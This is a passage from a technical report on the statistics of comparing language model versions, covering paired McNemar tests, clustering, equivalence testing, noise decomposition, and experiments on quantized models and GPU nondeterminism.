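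Those are standard errors of a single model's score. Pairing removes much of the effect of a hard passage, but grouping still matters if the paired differences within a group are similar. For example, a version that has become worse at reading tables might produce several negative flips on the questions about one table. Miller therefore applies the same correction to the differences.

Planners can use a simpler rule, the design effect. If each group has *m* questions and the differences within a group correlate at *r*, the variance grows by a factor of

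1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

If the 1,000 questions in the running example came from 100 passages with ten questions each, and *r* were 0.1, the factor would be 1.9. The minimum detectable difference would rise from 2.8 to 3.9 points.

When groups are large, even a tiny correlation within them greatly increases the number of questions needed. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups of about 859 questions. For one pair of models, the correlation was only 0.036, but it raised the number of questions needed to confirm their difference from about 430 to about 13,600, more than the test contains.

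Whether subjects should count as groups depends on the claim. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, sorted the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each simulated test drew a different selection of these categories, but 99% of the time when every test had the same mix, so no correction was necessary in the second case. Kotawala's larger requirement is therefore appropriate for a claim about subjects in general, but too strict for a team that only wants to know how two versions compare on those 14 subjects in those proportions.

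Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu took 100 arithmetic problems from GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. A method that resampled whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. When Qiu took 40 software tasks from a single code repository, the equivalent intervals never contained the true score, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

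Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval to match. This restored coverage to 93% to 98% on the concentrated tests when each score was the average share of correct answers. It worked less well for a score that gave credit if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Qiu studied single scores, so a team comparing versions would have to estimate the correlation from earlier paired differences instead.

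### Small tests and few flips

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages follow when they are based on enough independent observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions to see what happens when there are too few. With 100 questions, a 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. In small tests, intervals for paired differences and for clustered questions also contained the true value less often than they should, as did intervals from the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the observed results.

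The interval fails worst when no question flips. Every paired difference is then zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the versions had been proved equally good. But a true flip rate of nearly 3% is still plausible after 100 questions without a flip.

The exact McNemar test avoids the approximation, but it has little power when there are few flips. Five flips in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so no result with five or fewer flips can be significant at the 5% level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible accuracies and narrow it as results come in. These did well in their simulations, although the simulated data mostly followed the method's own assumptions. When they changed those assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal-approximation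 intervals. The paired simulations also drew the two models' accuracies independently, which fits two unrelated models better than two versions of one model.

The approximation works well in larger tests. Kotawala simulated 500-question comparisons with five kinds of paired test, and all five had false-positive rates within about 1 percentage point of 5%. But the number of flips matters more than the number of questions. A 1,000-question test with a flip rate of 1% has only about ten flips, so an evaluator should treat it as a small test.

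### Many tests at once

If two versions perform equally well, a team that compares them on ten separate tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests like the running example, each result would need a p-value below 0.5%, and the minimum detectable difference on each would rise from 2.8 to 3.6 points. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

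Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient still. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags, so it may suit a first screening better than a release decision. Kotawala fixed the list of comparisons before looking at any p-values, as all of these corrections require.

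Sometimes the team wants a single verdict on whether the new version is worse anywhere. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach one. The first pools the flips from all the tests into one large test. With ten tests of 1,000 questions each, pooling would detect a general decline of about 0.9 points. But if the score fell by 3 points on one test and did not change on the other nine, the pooled difference would be only 0.3 points and would probably go undetected. The second method takes the test with the most striking loss and simulates how often the worst of ten would look that bad by chance. The third, Fisher's method, combines the ten p-values. In simulations, pooling had the most power when every test declined and the worst-case method had the most when only one did, with Fisher's method in between.

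They suggest flagging a version if any of the three methods finds a loss at the 5% level. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 15%, though the rate in their simulations was usually lower. A team that needs a strict 5% limit can choose one method beforehand.

### Looking before the end

Evaluators often watch results accumulate and are tempted to stop as soon as the difference becomes significant. Each time they test the results, they risk another false positive. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%, and it keeps rising with further tests. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the number of questions in advance and testing once, but they can't do that when monitoring a model indefinitely.

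Kotawala uses a test that remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the direction of each flip. If the versions are equally good, every bet is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare a difference as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. Nobody knows the best way to bet beforehand, so the method splits the dollar evenly among 98 gamblers, each assuming a different share of negative flips between 1% and 99%.

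This freedom requires more data. After 100 flips, the total reaches 20 dollars only if at least 66 went the same way, whereas a single planned test needs 61. With the 60–40 split in the running example, the gamblers would have slightly less than they started with. In Kotawala's simulations, the betting test needed on average about twice as many questions as a single planned test, though it can still finish early when the difference is large.

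### Showing that two versions are equivalent

Suppose the 100 flips had split 55 to 45. The new version would be 1.0 point worse, and the exact test would give a p-value of 37%, far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0, so a loss of 2 or even 3 points would remain plausible.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by at least the equivalence margin. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, and the evaluator declares the versions equivalent only if one test rules out a loss as large as the margin and the other rules out a gain that large. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) applies this procedure to ratings of the same text segments under two conditions. Using the same segments removes variation between them, just as pairing does for questions.

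With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to Kaplan's check that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at its own end. The table shows three possible results with a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points:

| Questions | Negative and positive flips | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
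|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 and 45 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 | No | Not shown |
| 12,000 | 600 and 600 | 0.0 | −0.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| 12,000 | 636 and 564 | −0.6 | −1.1 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

The results in the last row are compatible because the new version is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the evaluator decided would matter. The same pattern occurs in *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that compares models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same 900 puzzles. McNemar's test found a difference for four of 12 models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and a paired equivalence test placed all 12 within the chosen margin of 10 points. That margin would be far too wide for most comparisons of successive versions.

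*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that the flip rate also affects how many questions an equivalence test needs. If the versions are equally accurate and flip on 10% of questions, showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power takes about 2,100 questions. If the new version is actually 1 point worse, only 1 point separates it from the margin, and the test needs about 6,200. The number grows without limit as the true loss approaches 2 points. A plan that assumes no difference therefore gives a minimum, and a developer who expects compression to reduce accuracy slightly should allow for that loss when choosing the number of questions.

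The evaluator has to choose the margin, because no statistical formula can supply it. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the typical spread of scores and partly because human raters usually differed by more than that. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. These are reasonable grounds for a rating scale, but disagreement between raters doesn't show how much lost quality a user would tolerate. The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to produce the desired conclusion.

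*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support. It has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect significant, so a bound on the effect is more informative than a p-value. For the 55–45 split, the tightest margin would be 2.6 points. A developer who could accept a 3-point loss would have enough evidence to release the new version, but one who could accept only a 2-point loss would need a longer test.

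## How much noise existing evaluation results contain

An evaluator planning a paired comparison has to estimate how noisy the differences will be before running it. Wang measured this noise on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had one answer per question from each model, while for MATH-500 Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. For each benchmark, Wang calculated the standard error of the paired difference for every pair of models, then focused on pairs with similar scores, because telling a very strong model from a very weak one doesn't require a statistical test.

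### Separating data noise from prediction noise

With one answer per question, only the total noise is visible. Several answers per question make it possible to split the total, because variation among one model's answers to the same question can only be prediction noise. The two parts add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

In a paired comparison, the prediction variance is the sum of the two versions' prediction variances. The data variance depends on how much the gap between the versions changes from question to question. If the new version is 2 percentage points less likely to succeed on every question, the data variance is zero, however much the questions differ in difficulty. If the new version is much worse on some questions and better on others, the data variance is large, because a different selection of questions could have changed the result.

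Data noise and prediction noise are easy to confuse when there are few answers per question. An average of five answers still contains some randomness, so the spread of those averages across questions includes prediction noise as well as data noise. On MATH-500, Wang found that treating the whole spread as data noise made the estimate of paired data variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions don't help, because the error shifts every question's estimate in the same direction. Evaluators can correct it by estimating the leftover prediction noise and subtracting it.

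### About half the unpaired variance

Wang found that when each model answers each question once, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the models' accuracy. An unpaired comparison has twice that variance. Readers can therefore estimate the noise in published results without seeing the individual answers. For two models that each solve about half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, so a gap must be about 4.4 points to be significant, compared with 6.2 points under the unpaired formula.

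Wang explains the pattern with a model in which both systems have the same chance of success, *u*, on a given question. Two independent attempts then disagree with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). Most questions are either very easy or very hard for current models, so Wang models *u* with a beta distribution, which at 50% accuracy is U-shaped, with peaks near 0 and 1. Averaging the disagreement over that distribution gives exactly *p*(1 − *p*).

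All the noise in this model is prediction noise, so running one system twice would produce as many flips as comparing two systems. At 50% accuracy, the flip rate would be 25%. The running example in the previous section had a flip rate of only 10%, because the chance of a correct answer was either 95% or 5% on every question. Wang's rule is a reasonable starting assumption for two versions of one model, but a null comparison on the actual test is a better guide.

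On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score little better than guessing disagree more often than the rule predicts. Two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard also deviated from the rule because their developers had used a fixed filter instead of drawing a fresh answer from the model.

### What averaging adds

Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. Models trained on similar material by similar methods tend to do badly on the same questions, so most of the noise left after pairing is prediction noise, which averaging can reduce.

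The HumanEval example from the first section shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging. Wang rounds the standard errors before calculating the thresholds in the table, so the unpaired threshold is 12 points here instead of 11.

| Analysis | Standard error | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, with averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
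| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging alone helps as much as pairing alone. In the beta model at 50% accuracy, half of the unpaired variance is data noise, which pairing removes, and half is prediction noise, which averaging removes. Doing both would leave no variance if the two models were equally likely to answer each question correctly. Real models differ on individual questions, so a standard error of 1 to 2 points remains. The true difference would have to be about 3 to 6 points to be detected with 80% power.

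Wang's second example uses two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Developers often test a model repeatedly during training and plot its scores as a curve. On SWE-bench Verified, run B's curve stayed above run A's throughout. This consistent gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because every point on both curves comes from the same 500 questions. The curves therefore show prediction noise but not data noise.

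When Wang resampled the questions and ignored the pairing, run A often came out ahead. A paired analysis with one answer per question gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5. A difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 2,000 comparisons of equally good runs.

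Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints takes little extra compute, because a developer who plots a training curve has already collected the answers. It assumes that the model's ability hardly changes over those few steps, so differences between the checkpoints are mostly noise. This assumption seems to have held here. In these runs, the standard error from data noise was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so five independent answers from a single checkpoint should have raised the z-score to about 3.6. But the averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than the final checkpoint, so it would hide most of any sudden deterioration at the last step.

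In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoint averaging more widely. They used small models to forecast a larger model's scores, and averaging over checkpoints reduced the forecast error on 20 of 30 tests. Averaging also made rankings partway through training a better guide to the final ranking. They caution that it reduces only one of many sources of noise. Training the same model again from a different random starting point might give a different result, and averaging within one run can't reveal that.

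Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang imagines a model that has a 10% chance of solving any question and another that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% compared with 10%. But if users can make many attempts and reliably check the answers, the first model will eventually solve every question, while the second will still solve only half.

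All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the same balance of noise may not hold for ratings of writing quality, or for measures of how often a model refuses a request or flatters its user.

### More questions or more answers

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between asking more questions and collecting more answers to each. With *K* answers to each of N questions, Miller's formula from the previous section gives the variance of the average difference as

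(*ω*² + *σ*²/*K*)/N,

where *ω*² is the paired data variance and *σ*² is now the two versions' combined prediction variance. If each version can give B answers in total, then N = B/*K* and the variance becomes (*Kω*² + *σ*²)/B. This is smallest when *K* is 1. New questions are therefore the better purchase as long as they are available and cost no more than repeats.

The table uses the same spread of difficulty and correlation as Miller's example in the previous section, but adds prediction noise. With the corrected variance, *ω*² is 1/12, and scoring answers as right or wrong makes *σ*² equal to 1/3.

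| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers per version | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 8.1 points |

If the test has only 500 questions, collecting four answers to each is clearly worthwhile because it lowers the limit from 8.1 points to 5.1, but no number of repeats could lower it below 3.6.

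Repeated answers are more valuable when the versions are very similar. In Wang's two training runs, the prediction variance was about 36 times the data variance. At that ratio, four answers to each of 500 questions give a standard error only 4% larger than one answer to each of 2,000, so repeating a question reduces the standard error almost as much as adding a new one.

A new question often costs more than one more answer from each version, because somebody has to write and check it. If it costs *c* times as much, the formula implies that the best number of answers per question is √(*c* × *σ*²/*ω*²). With *c* = 4, this gives 4 answers under the table's assumptions and 12 for a pair like Wang's training runs.

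Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also considers adding different wordings of the same question. On a sample of 200 MMLU questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. Messing's method therefore adds new questions until they run out, then adds new wordings. Adding only questions stops improving the estimate once all of them have been used. These results are compatible with Wang's finding that prediction noise usually dominates, because Messing studied the accuracy of single scores, which include all the variance from question difficulty, while Wang studied differences between models, where pairing removes most of that variance.

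However the team divides its budget, it should average the answers to each question before calculating a standard error, because ten answers to each of 200 questions are not 2,000 independent observations. Kaplan asks each question in several paraphrases and, for the same reason, resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

The number of answers can also vary between questions. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a two-step procedure that asks every question a few times, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to how much the answers to each question varied. A question the model gets right half the time would receive more than twice as many answers as one it gets right 95% of the time. The first step can miss real variation, because a model with an 80% chance of success will get three out of three right about half the time,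 and the procedure would then treat its answers to that question as if they didn't vary. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier statistical work showing that a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than an equal split.

### Lowering the temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely one. Miller advises against setting it to zero to eliminate prediction noise, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

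Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single answer at normal temperature, but the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging several answers to each question.

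Changing the sampling temperature can also change the same model's score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, its average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, fit the argument. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

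Miller's example concerns one model's score, and the argument is weaker for two nearly identical versions. At temperature zero, both might give the same answer to almost every question, which would leave few flips and a small standard error. But the result would apply only at that temperature, and users may run the versions at another. When a test needs only a one-word answer, an evaluator can often avoid the problem by reading the model's probability for the correct word.

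### Giving both versions the same random numbers

Evaluators can also reduce prediction noise without changing either version's behaviour. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program uses random numbers to pick one. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give both models the same random numbers at each step. Two identical copies of a model would then produce identical answers, so there would be no flips.

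Suppose the old version has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the new version has a 75% chance. With separate random numbers, they disagree on 40% of attempts, with only the new version right on 22.5% and only the old version right on 17.5%. With shared random numbers, the new version succeeds whenever the old one does, and on another 5% of attempts. Each version's accuracy is unchanged, so the average difference is still 5 points, but the flip rate falls from 40% to 5%.

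Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on computer science questions from MMLU. When the models shared random numbers, the comparison needed 40% fewer answers to reach the same precision. The reduction was as high as 75% for more similar models, but there was almost no reduction for very different ones.

Wang calls fixing the random numbers brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. These results suggest that the benefit fades gradually as models diverge, which makes the method promising for successive checkpoints or compressed copies. However, the mathematical guarantees cover only one-token answers. In a long answer, once the two models choose different words, they continue from different texts, so the benefit may shrink. The method as tested also requires models with the same token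 vocabulary and access to their next-token probabilities, which outside evaluators of a commercial model often lack.

Sharing random numbers between two models produces more ties when a judge picks the better of their answers, so both models win less often. In a ranking of six models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues could not distinguish an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from its 8-bit compressed copy using separate random numbers, but the original ranked higher when the models shared them. For a comparison of only two versions, the share of wins minus the share of losses should in theory be the same on average with or without sharing, so it is safer to report than the win rate.

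Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, match complete answers instead of single tokens. They first draw an answer from the old version. If the new version is at least as likely to give that answer, they use it for both. If the new version is only 80% as likely to give it, they keep it 80% of the time and otherwise draw a replacement from the answers that the new version is more likely to give than the old one. Each version's answers still follow its own probabilities, but the two versions give the same answer as often as possible. When they do, their scores cancel in a comparison of averages, so a judge often doesn't need to score them.

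In three training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the combined cost of generating and scoring answers by 46% to 51% at the same precision. Zhang and colleagues chose that precision after completing the runs, and they scored each distinct answer only once, so their error estimates leave out any inconsistency in the judge. The method also requires the exact probability of every complete answer.

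### Which leaderboard gaps are large enough

Kotawala applied paired tests to results that people already use to rank models. The first set came from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gives 10 pairs of models per benchmark and 40 comparisons in total. For each comparison, Kotawala calculated how many questions would be needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the comparison unresolved if the benchmark had fewer.

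Eleven of the 40 pairs were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. Correcting for 40 comparisons raised the unresolved count to 14. Kotawala also checked the sample-size formula on three resolved pairs by repeatedly drawing the number of questions it prescribed from the real results. McNemar's test found the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws, close to the intended 80%.

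The second set was the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Kotawala compared each model with the one ranked just below it, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved. The number of questions needed to resolve a pair depended on both the gap between the two models and how strongly their scores correlated. The second and third models differed by 1.73 points and their scores correlated at 0.93, so about 780 questions would have been enough to resolve them. The fifth and sixth differed by slightly more, 1.88 points, but their scores correlated at only 0.45, so they needed about 5,800.

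Treating the 14 subjects as groups raised the unresolved count to six of nine, but this higher count applies only to claims about subjects in general. The count was five or six in nearly every resample of the subjects, though other ways of grouping the questions gave counts from five to nine. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, also found that model rankings on the older MMLU vary substantially between subjects.

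A pair can be unresolved even when its p-value is low, because it counts as resolved only if its gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5%. The 0.46-point HellaSwag gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B from the previous section was borderline on McNemar's test but is clearly unresolved, because detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 20,000 questions, twice as many as HellaSwag has. The 0.86-point gap between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro is also unresolved, although Kotawala's figures imply a p-value of about 0.7%.

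The models in an unresolved pair may still differ. Two other unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro have similar gaps of 0.10 and 0.08 points. In the first pair, the scores correlate at 0.99, and a 90% confidence interval that ignores subject groups runs from roughly 0 to 0.2 points, which is strong evidence that the models are practically equivalent on this test. In the second pair, the correlation is 0.49. If both models get about half the questions right, the interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.8 points, so either model could be more than half a point better.

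## Experiments with compressed models and repeat runs

Compressed models are better than leaderboard models for checking whether a paired test gives the right result, because nobody knows the true difference between two models on a leaderboard. A developer who compresses a model by storing its internal numbers at lower precision knows exactly what changed, and the loss of accuracy is usually small. The original remains available, so an evaluator can run it again as a null comparison.

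Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, compared compressed copies of four downloadable models with the originals: Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, Mistral Small 3.1 and the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. They used six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions)
- Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles (5,761)
- MATH (5,000)
- GPQA, a science test (1,192)
- MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems (756)
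- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions (541)

That makes 25,282 questions. The total for the 70B model was 20,282 because the team left out the MATH benchmark. The original model had scored close to zero on it, apparently because of a mismatch in how the software read its answers.

Each original model ran at 16-bit precision on eight H100 GPUs, using the vLLM serving software. The p-values in the tables are one-sided. Kübler and colleagues subtract the new score from the old one, so a loss is positive in their tables but negative here.

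### Four runs that should show nothing

The team began by comparing the 8B Instruct model with itself, in four runs that should not affect accuracy.

| What changed | Change in accuracy | Flip rate | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain rerun) | +0.02 points | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Serving software | +0.08 points | 2.8% | 0.79 |
| One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 points | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| Older GPUs (A100) | +0.14 points | 2.7% | 0.92 |

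None of the runs shows a significant loss. All four scored slightly higher than the first run, but they share that run as their baseline, so if it scored a little low by chance, all four would look better by comparison.

The average flip rates conceal large differences between benchmarks. The plain rerun produced 331 flips, with 328 in MATH, three in IFEval and none in the other four benchmarks. When the number or type of GPUs changed, 6% to 7% of answers flipped on MATH and IFEval, where the model has to write out a response, compared with about 0.5% to 2% on the others. An evaluator needs a null flip rate for each benchmark, because a flip rate of 5% would be unremarkable on MATH but would suggest a real change on MuSR.

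### Why an unchanged model changes its answers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, the 16-bit format that most of these models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then adds 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each addition rounds back down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

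A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel. The split depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many requests they process together. Different splits produce different rounding errors, which are usually too small to matter. But when two possible next words are almost equally likely, these errors can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

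Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, also found exact ties. Across 19 models, the two leading tokens had identical BF16 scores at a median of 1.16% of steps. If ties were scattered at random, a 200-token answer would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one. Most changes of wording would not affect whether the final answer is correct, but a longer answer has more steps at which a rounding error could affect it, which fits the high flip rate on MATH.

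On a shared server, the number of requests processed together (the batch size) depends on how busy the server is. The AI company Thinking Machines identifies this varying load as the main reason hosted models give different answers at temperature zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison, 2025). The company also released software that does the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a serving program, built on this software to make its output fully repeatable. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the Thinking Machines software slows the main calculations by about 20%, and its results still depend on the type of GPU.

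Repeatable output makes bugs easier to trace, but it also makes a plain rerun useless as a null comparison. The rerun would flip no answers, although a harmless change of hardware might still flip 2% or 3% of them. Compared with that rerun, a compressed copy would look more unusual than it is. A run on a different number of GPUs gives a fairer baseline.

### Reasoning models

Rounding errors matter more for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition test, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups, compared with just under 2 points for the ordinary models.

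AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. This model's standard deviation on it was about 9.1 points, the same as 30 coin tosses would give, so a single run at temperature zero was roughly as repeatable as a random draw. On 500 MATH questions, its standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged in wording at some point.

Calculating in FP32 removed nearly all the variation. Only 2.2% of the MATH answers diverged, and the AIME'24 score did not change. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, and users will normally run the 16-bit version. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several answers per question where the budget allows, and using FP32 for single runs at temperature zero.

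Kübler and colleagues took the sampling approach with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They ran it 24 times on each question in GPQA and AIME25 and averaged the results for each question. Because these averages can take many values between 0 and 1, a test that counts flips does not apply. The team instead used a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of the questions' paired differences at random and counts how often the average loss is at least as large as the observed one.

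A rerun scored 0.47 points higher than the first run, and a version with an 8-bit cache (which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far) scored 0.16 points lower. Neither result was significant. A version with a known handicap, a limit of 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000, lost 7 points, and the test easily detected the loss. The p-values for the other two runs imply a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so a true loss would have to be about 1.5 points for the experiment to detect it four times out of five. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about smaller losses in reasoning models.

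### Thirteen compressed copies

The main experiment covered 13 modified versions of the four models. In the table, "weights" are a model's stored numbers and "activations" are the numbers it calculates while running.

| Model and compression | Change in accuracy (points) | Flip rate | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4-bit weights (w4a16) | −1.73 | 12.6% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
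| 8B, FP8 | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights (w8a16) | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, FP8-dynamic | −0.05 | 7.6% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (w8a8) | −0.02 | 7.5% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache (KV-FP8) | −0.79 | 9.0% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 70B, 4-bit weights | −39.46 | 53.1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 70B, FP8-dynamic | −0.20 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 0.11 | 0.061 |
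| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.61 | 4.2% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Mistral, FP8-dynamic | −0.09 | 6.8% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |
| 8B base, pruned and retrained | −2.59 | 21.0% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The clearest small loss on the 8B model was 0.79 points, from the 8-bit cache. There were 1,241 negative flips and 1,042 positive ones, which gives a pooled p-value of 0.000017. An unpaired comparison would have a standard error of about 0.44 points, so the same loss would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

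However, a software bug forced the team to run MATH on one GPU for the 8-bit cache, while the baseline used eight, so both the cache and the number of GPUs changed on that benchmark. The GPU difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the A100 run also used one GPU for MATH and its MATH flips split almost evenly, 183 to 185. Without MATH, the 8-bit cache still has 793 negative flips and 695 positive ones, a loss of about 0.5 points with a p-value of roughly 0.006.

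The 70B model's 39-point drop shows why a significant result needs investigating. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same copy in other serving software, the loss was much smaller, and they suspect a bug in vLLM. The test correctly detected that the model performed worse when served with vLLM, but compression was probably not the main reason.

### When the three tests disagree

The three p-values in each row come from the three methods in the section on statistics, where the largest-drop test is called the worst-case method. The pooled test is best at finding a general decline, and the largest-drop test is best at finding a loss on a single benchmark. The largest-drop test uses the benchmark whose share of negative flips is the most standard errors above one half. Fisher's method sums the logarithms of the separate p-values, so several moderately low p-values can count as much as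 one very low one.

The tests can disagree widely, as they do for the 8B copy with 8-bit weights. Its flips split 577 to 549 overall, which does not indicate a loss. But they split 17 to 4 on GPQA, where the share of negative flips is 2.8 standard errors above one half, and 10 to 3 on MuSR. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method therefore give p-values of about 0.01.

These two tests also depend on how the evaluator divides the questions into benchmarks. GPQA and MMLU-Pro both consist of difficult academic questions. If the evaluator had counted them as one benchmark, their flips would have split 155 to 167, and none of the three tests would have found a significant loss. The pooled test doesn't depend on the grouping, because it gives every flip the same weight.

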